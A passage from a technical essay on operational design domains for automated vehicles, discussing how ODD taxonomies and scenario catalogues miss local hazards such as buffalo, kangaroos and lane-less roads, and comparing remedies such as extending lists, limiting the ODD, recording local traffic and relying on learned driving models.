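ISO's best answer to this is to let the buyer define the ODD. A city council buying an automated bus service can write its own ODD definition into the specification, and the manufacturer then has to show that its vehicle meets it. The council has an advantage because its staff drive among the buffalo every day, although people who live with a hazard may find it too ordinary to write down, as with other driving habits. The makers of the formats are also becoming a little less European. Most of the 21 organisations that wrote OpenODD 1.0.0,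 which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, are European, but they include Tata Consultancy Services and Vayavya Labs from India.

An inapplicable dimension is a harder problem, because the fault is in an existing entry. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned the ISO list into a template that software can check, using Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. In their example, the template has no default for the side of the road, so the user has to choose left or right. Lane width defaults to 2.7 m, and the software accepts only values from 2.7 to 3.2 m.

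If someone used this example unchanged to describe a village road without lanes, they could correctly record that it has no lane markings, but the software would still give it a lane 2.7 m wide because nobody had entered anything else. A scenario generator reading the file would then place vehicles in a lane that doesn't exist. Adding buffalo, auto-rickshaws and pushcarts to the template would not fix this error.

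The range is also a problem because a 3.5 m lane, the width used for the cut-in in UN Regulation 157, would fail the check. Skoglund and colleagues also mention a rule that lanes must be wider than 2.6 m if the ODD includes trucks. A 2.7 m lane satisfies that rule, but the median heavy bus or truck filmed in Chennai was 2.92 m wide and would not fit in it. These numbers only illustrate how the language works, and changing them takes seconds. But templates are meant to be reused, and a user who sees no error message has little reason to check the defaults.

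ISO's rules allow users to fix the list properly by ignoring attributes that aren't relevant to where the vehicle operates and by adding whole attributes as well as values. A tester could drop lane width for the village road and add the usual sideways distance between moving vehicles, measured from drone footage. But the extension clause doesn't help the tester recognise that lane width should be dropped.

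A longer list need not make testing impractical, because engineers don't have to run every combination of values. The motorway cut-in had 308 combinations, and five more attributes with two values each would raise that to 9,856. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values at least once. The seven speeds and eleven gaps alone require 77 tests for that, and the five new attributes can usually share those tests with few or no extra runs. However, this approach may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

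Local extensions can also become inconsistent. If one Indian state adds "cattle" and another adds "bovine", a search of a shared scenario library for the first term will miss the second state's tests. ISO asks users to define local names for road types so that others can map them to the listed types. This helps reconcile the names but can lose information. An Australian road along a stock route, where drovers walk cattle, might map to "minor or local road", which indicates low traffic volume but not the presence of cattle.

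### Staying where the list fits

A manufacturer can avoid much of this work by operating only on roads that the list describes well. This is a legitimate use of an ODD, which exists to state limits. A company that has tested on fenced motorways and drives only there can support its claims with evidence. In India, the Mumbai–Pune Expressway, which bans motorcycles and auto-rickshaws, is a much easier place to start than central Chennai. A limited service can also collect recordings for the next stage without exposing the public to a system untested on their streets.

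A simple way to state the limit is by country. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* begins each description of a system with a country code, followed by codes for road users, road types, weather and speed. Listing a road type implies that the vehicle can also handle the markings, edges, signs and surfaces that usually go with it. This makes "India, urban" a much larger and less clear claim than "Germany, highway", because it includes whatever is usual on Indian city streets, and the tester still has to find out what that is.

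Defining an ODD by a boundary on a map raises a similar difficulty. Under the ISO standard, if an ODD includes a zone, everything inside the zone belongs to the ODD unless the definition explicitly excludes it. A developer who draws a boundary around a town in Gujarat therefore includes its buffalo even if the definition never mentions them, and needs a term for them in order to exclude them.

The limit of what exclusion can do follows from treating a taxonomy as a function. If T(s) is the description of a situation s, a rule R for what is inside the ODD can use only that description:

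inside or outside = R(T(s))

When two situations have the same description, R has to give the same answer for both. If a list contains "animal, crossing" but nothing about how animals move, a manufacturer can't exclude leaping animals without also excluding walking ones. Software in the vehicle has the same limit when it checks whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD. In Shakeri's formal account, the sensors measure the current values of the listed attributes at various times and places, so the check can use only those attributes.

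Whether an unlisted animal falls inside an ODD depends on the default for anything the ODD doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, notes that OpenODD's users can set this default for the whole definition or for single attributes. A manufacturer could permit all roadside buildings but only the road users it lists. If it listed only cars, trucks and buses, a buffalo would be outside the ODD.

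On the road, that works only if the vehicle can distinguish the buffalo from a car, truck or bus, and a network with no output for animals may fail to do so.

### Leaving the ODD with 40 metres to spare

A vehicle can anticipate some limits of its area of operation by comparing its position with a map, or the time with the hour of sunset, and can stop well before it crosses them. It cannot use a map or clock to predict when an animal, or a person climbing through a motorway fence, will enter that area.

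ISO expects a system to foresee the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) early enough to ask a person to take over, continue with reduced capability, or stop safely. At 100 km/h, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes about 193 m. If a kangaroo jumps out 40 m ahead, the vehicle can't stop in time even by braking hard, which takes 51 m. It still has to detect the animal, predict where it will land, and brake or steer, just as it would if kangaroos were inside its ODD. Excluding a hazard that appears suddenly from the ODD therefore saves the developer almost no engineering.

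Limiting the area of operation doesn't save much testing either. ISO recommends tests inside the operational design domain (ODD), across its boundary and outside it, for example to check that the system doesn't switch on where it shouldn't. A manufacturer that excludes buffalo from the ODD therefore still needs to include them in its tests.

Developers can reply that they don't need to exclude the animal itself. They can exclude the places and times where it is common, in terms that every taxonomy has. Say a fleet plans to drive a million kilometres a year on Australian country roads and would meet a kangaroo on or beside the road every 5,000 km, or 200 times. If 85% of those encounters happen between dusk and dawn, a daylight-only service would have 30. If it hit one animal in ten, the number of crashes would fall from 20 to 3. (All these figures are invented, and the last one assumes that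 the system does equally well by day and by night.)

That is a large improvement for one line in an ODD. The restriction also helps with gaps that nobody has identified, since a vehicle that stays off country roads avoids whatever is peculiar to them. But 30 encounters still need a tested response, and the people who live along those roads get no service after dark. If manufacturers everywhere limited themselves to roads that existing lists describe, the omitted roads would get automated driving last, or not at all.

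### Building the catalogue from local traffic

A local catalogue is built from recordings of the roads where the vehicle will operate. Analysts measure ranges and frequencies directly from these recordings, so they can correct wrong values better than a committee can. The scenarios also include ordinary local behaviour that experts forget to mention.

Singapore has served as an example for one method of building such a catalogue. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) defines scenario categories by combining tags that each describe one characteristic. The tags form trees. For example, "road user" might branch into "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and "vehicle" into "car" and "motorcycle". A category that uses the tag "vehicle" would then cover both cars and motorcycles, while one that uses "motorcycle" would cover only motorcycles.

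De Gelder and Op den Camp use the trees to strike a balance between broad categories, whose scenarios may have little in common, and narrow ones, which contain little variety. The trees also help with regional differences, because two countries can share the upper branches and define their own lower ones. Catalogues for Singapore and India could both include results for "vehicle cuts in", with auto-rickshaws as a separate category only in the Indian one. However, Singapore's roads are well marked, so tags that suit them could still fail where traffic doesn't follow lanes.

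The Japanese manufacturers' framework also mixes local and foreign material. Its ranges come from Japanese roads, and its coverage check draws partly on German and American crash data.

A catalogue can contain only what the recordings contain, and rare events take a lot of driving. If an event happens at random once every L kilometres on average, the chance that a recording of D kilometres misses it is

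P(miss) = e^(−D/L)

The DriveIndia dataset covers about 3,400 km. A recording of that length has a 3% chance of missing something that happens once every 1,000 km on average, but a 71% chance of missing something that happens once every 10,000 km. A taxi fleet could encounter an event that rare several times a day.

Measuring an event's range takes longer than seeing the event once. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one case from the most dangerous 5%, analysts need 59 cases. That means about 5,900 km of driving for a kind of cut-in that happens every 100 km, and 59,000 km for one that happens every 1,000 km. They should also spread the driving across the year, because recordings made only in the dry season will contain no monsoon traffic, however long they are.

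Crash files, insurance claims and interviews can fill some of these gaps. A tester who learns from a hospital that unlit carts cause crashes can stage a test with one without waiting to film it on the road. Places with similar roads can also pool their recordings, as long as they keep separate counts.

But more data won't correct a bad definition. A search that defines cut-ins by lanes will miss motorcycles that drift between gaps, even in a million kilometres of Indian traffic. A useful precaution is to have local drivers watch a random sample of the recordings, without a list of what to look for, and mark every moment when they would have slowed down. Comparing those moments with the search results shows how many the search found.

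### Relying on a system that has learned to drive

People drive in new countries without first studying a taxonomy. A driver from Munich who sees a kangaroo for the first time can tell that it is large, close and moving without having a category for it. Supporters of general learning hope that a system trained on enough varied driving will respond in the same way. Wayve, a British developer, presents a single learned driving model as its means of expanding into new countries.

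Relying on general learning is the only response that could deal with a gap before anybody has noticed it, because a system that learns directly from its sensor data needn't depend on anyone's list. It may learn that a calf on one verge and its mother on the other are a hazard, even though no engineer defined a dimension for that. It may also cope with a road without lanes, provided its training didn't teach it to follow a map's centreline.

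The earlier transfer experiments partly support this hope. Bhargava's American object detector kept most of its usefulness in India, but the American-trained prediction program did much worse in Taiwan than a local one, probably partly because the viewpoint changed. Neither experiment tested a complete modern driving system. Zheng used one in Queensland, but he had no comparable American log, so his count of safety-critical events doesn't show how many resulted from the change of country.

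Automated driving systems can also have trouble in their home country. In 2026 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had difficulties with construction zones and flooded roads in the United States, where it has by far the most experience. The ISO list already includes mobile work zones, so at least one of these problems had been identified. National lists and national training data can both leave a system unprepared for situations close to where it operates.

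Developers who rely on general learning still have to show that it worked, and averages are a poor way to show it. Imagine that a safety driver has to intervene once every 1,000 km at home. Abroad, the system drives equally well except that it fails at every herd of buffalo, which it meets once every 10,000 km. The rate abroad is then 1.1 interventions per 1,000 km instead of 1.0. With N thousand kilometres in each country, the expected difference is 0.1N interventions, and chance variation has a standard deviation of about √(2.1N). For the difference to reach the usual 95% level of significance,

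0.1N = 1.96 × √(2.1N), so N ≈ 807

The company would have to drive roughly 800,000 km in each country to have about an even chance of noticing the problem from the totals. It would find the problem in an afternoon with ten staged encounters with a dummy herd. Sorting the interventions by cause would also be much quicker than driving that distance, but a list of causes is another taxonomy. If the form has no box for animals, a safety driver may tick "other obstacle".

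A supporter of general learning could answer that human driving tests do not include buffalo either. Licensing authorities test people on a small sample of situations and trust them to generalise. They can do this because examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to drive, and because people tend to find the same things difficult. There is much less experience of how learned driving systems fail, and one faulty model can drive thousands of cars. The comparison would be fairer if developers tested their systems in countries they had kept out of the training data and published the results by type of encounter. Testing again after adding local data, on routes not used in training, would show how much that data helped.

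General learning can therefore make a list unnecessary inside the vehicle, but testers still need one outside it.

### Which response repairs which gap

A cautious developer entering India could start on an expressway, record traffic on the surrounding roads, extend the list with what local drivers notice in the recordings, and operate on those roads only after testing. Limiting the ODD to the expressway at first gives the developer time for the other work. This approach costs more than translating an existing catalogue, and a competitor that skips the recording and the additions to the list will reach the city first.

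The table assumes that developers carry out each response competently and use it alone.

| Gap | Extend the list | Limit the ODD | Build a local catalogue | Rely on general learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing value | repairs it once someone notices | avoids it by place or time; otherwise needs the missing term | repairs it if the recordings contain it and analysts don't file it under "other" | the vehicle may cope, but the tests still omit it |
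| Wrong range or frequency | repairs it if someone measures locally | works if the vehicle can measure the limit, such as wind speed | repairs it best, given enough recordings | may cope with values close to those in training |
| Missing dimension | repairs it, but the gap is hard to notice | avoids it only by place or time | repairs it if analysts record the feature | may learn the feature without a name for it |
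| Inapplicable dimension | extra values don't help; users have to replace the dimension | works if the vehicle can stay off such roads | repairs it only if analysts define events without that dimension | may cope if the system doesn't depend on that dimension |
| False link | extra entries don't help; someone has to remove the rule | works where the link really holds | can expose it, unless the search discards the cases that break it | may copy it from a simulator that contains the same link |
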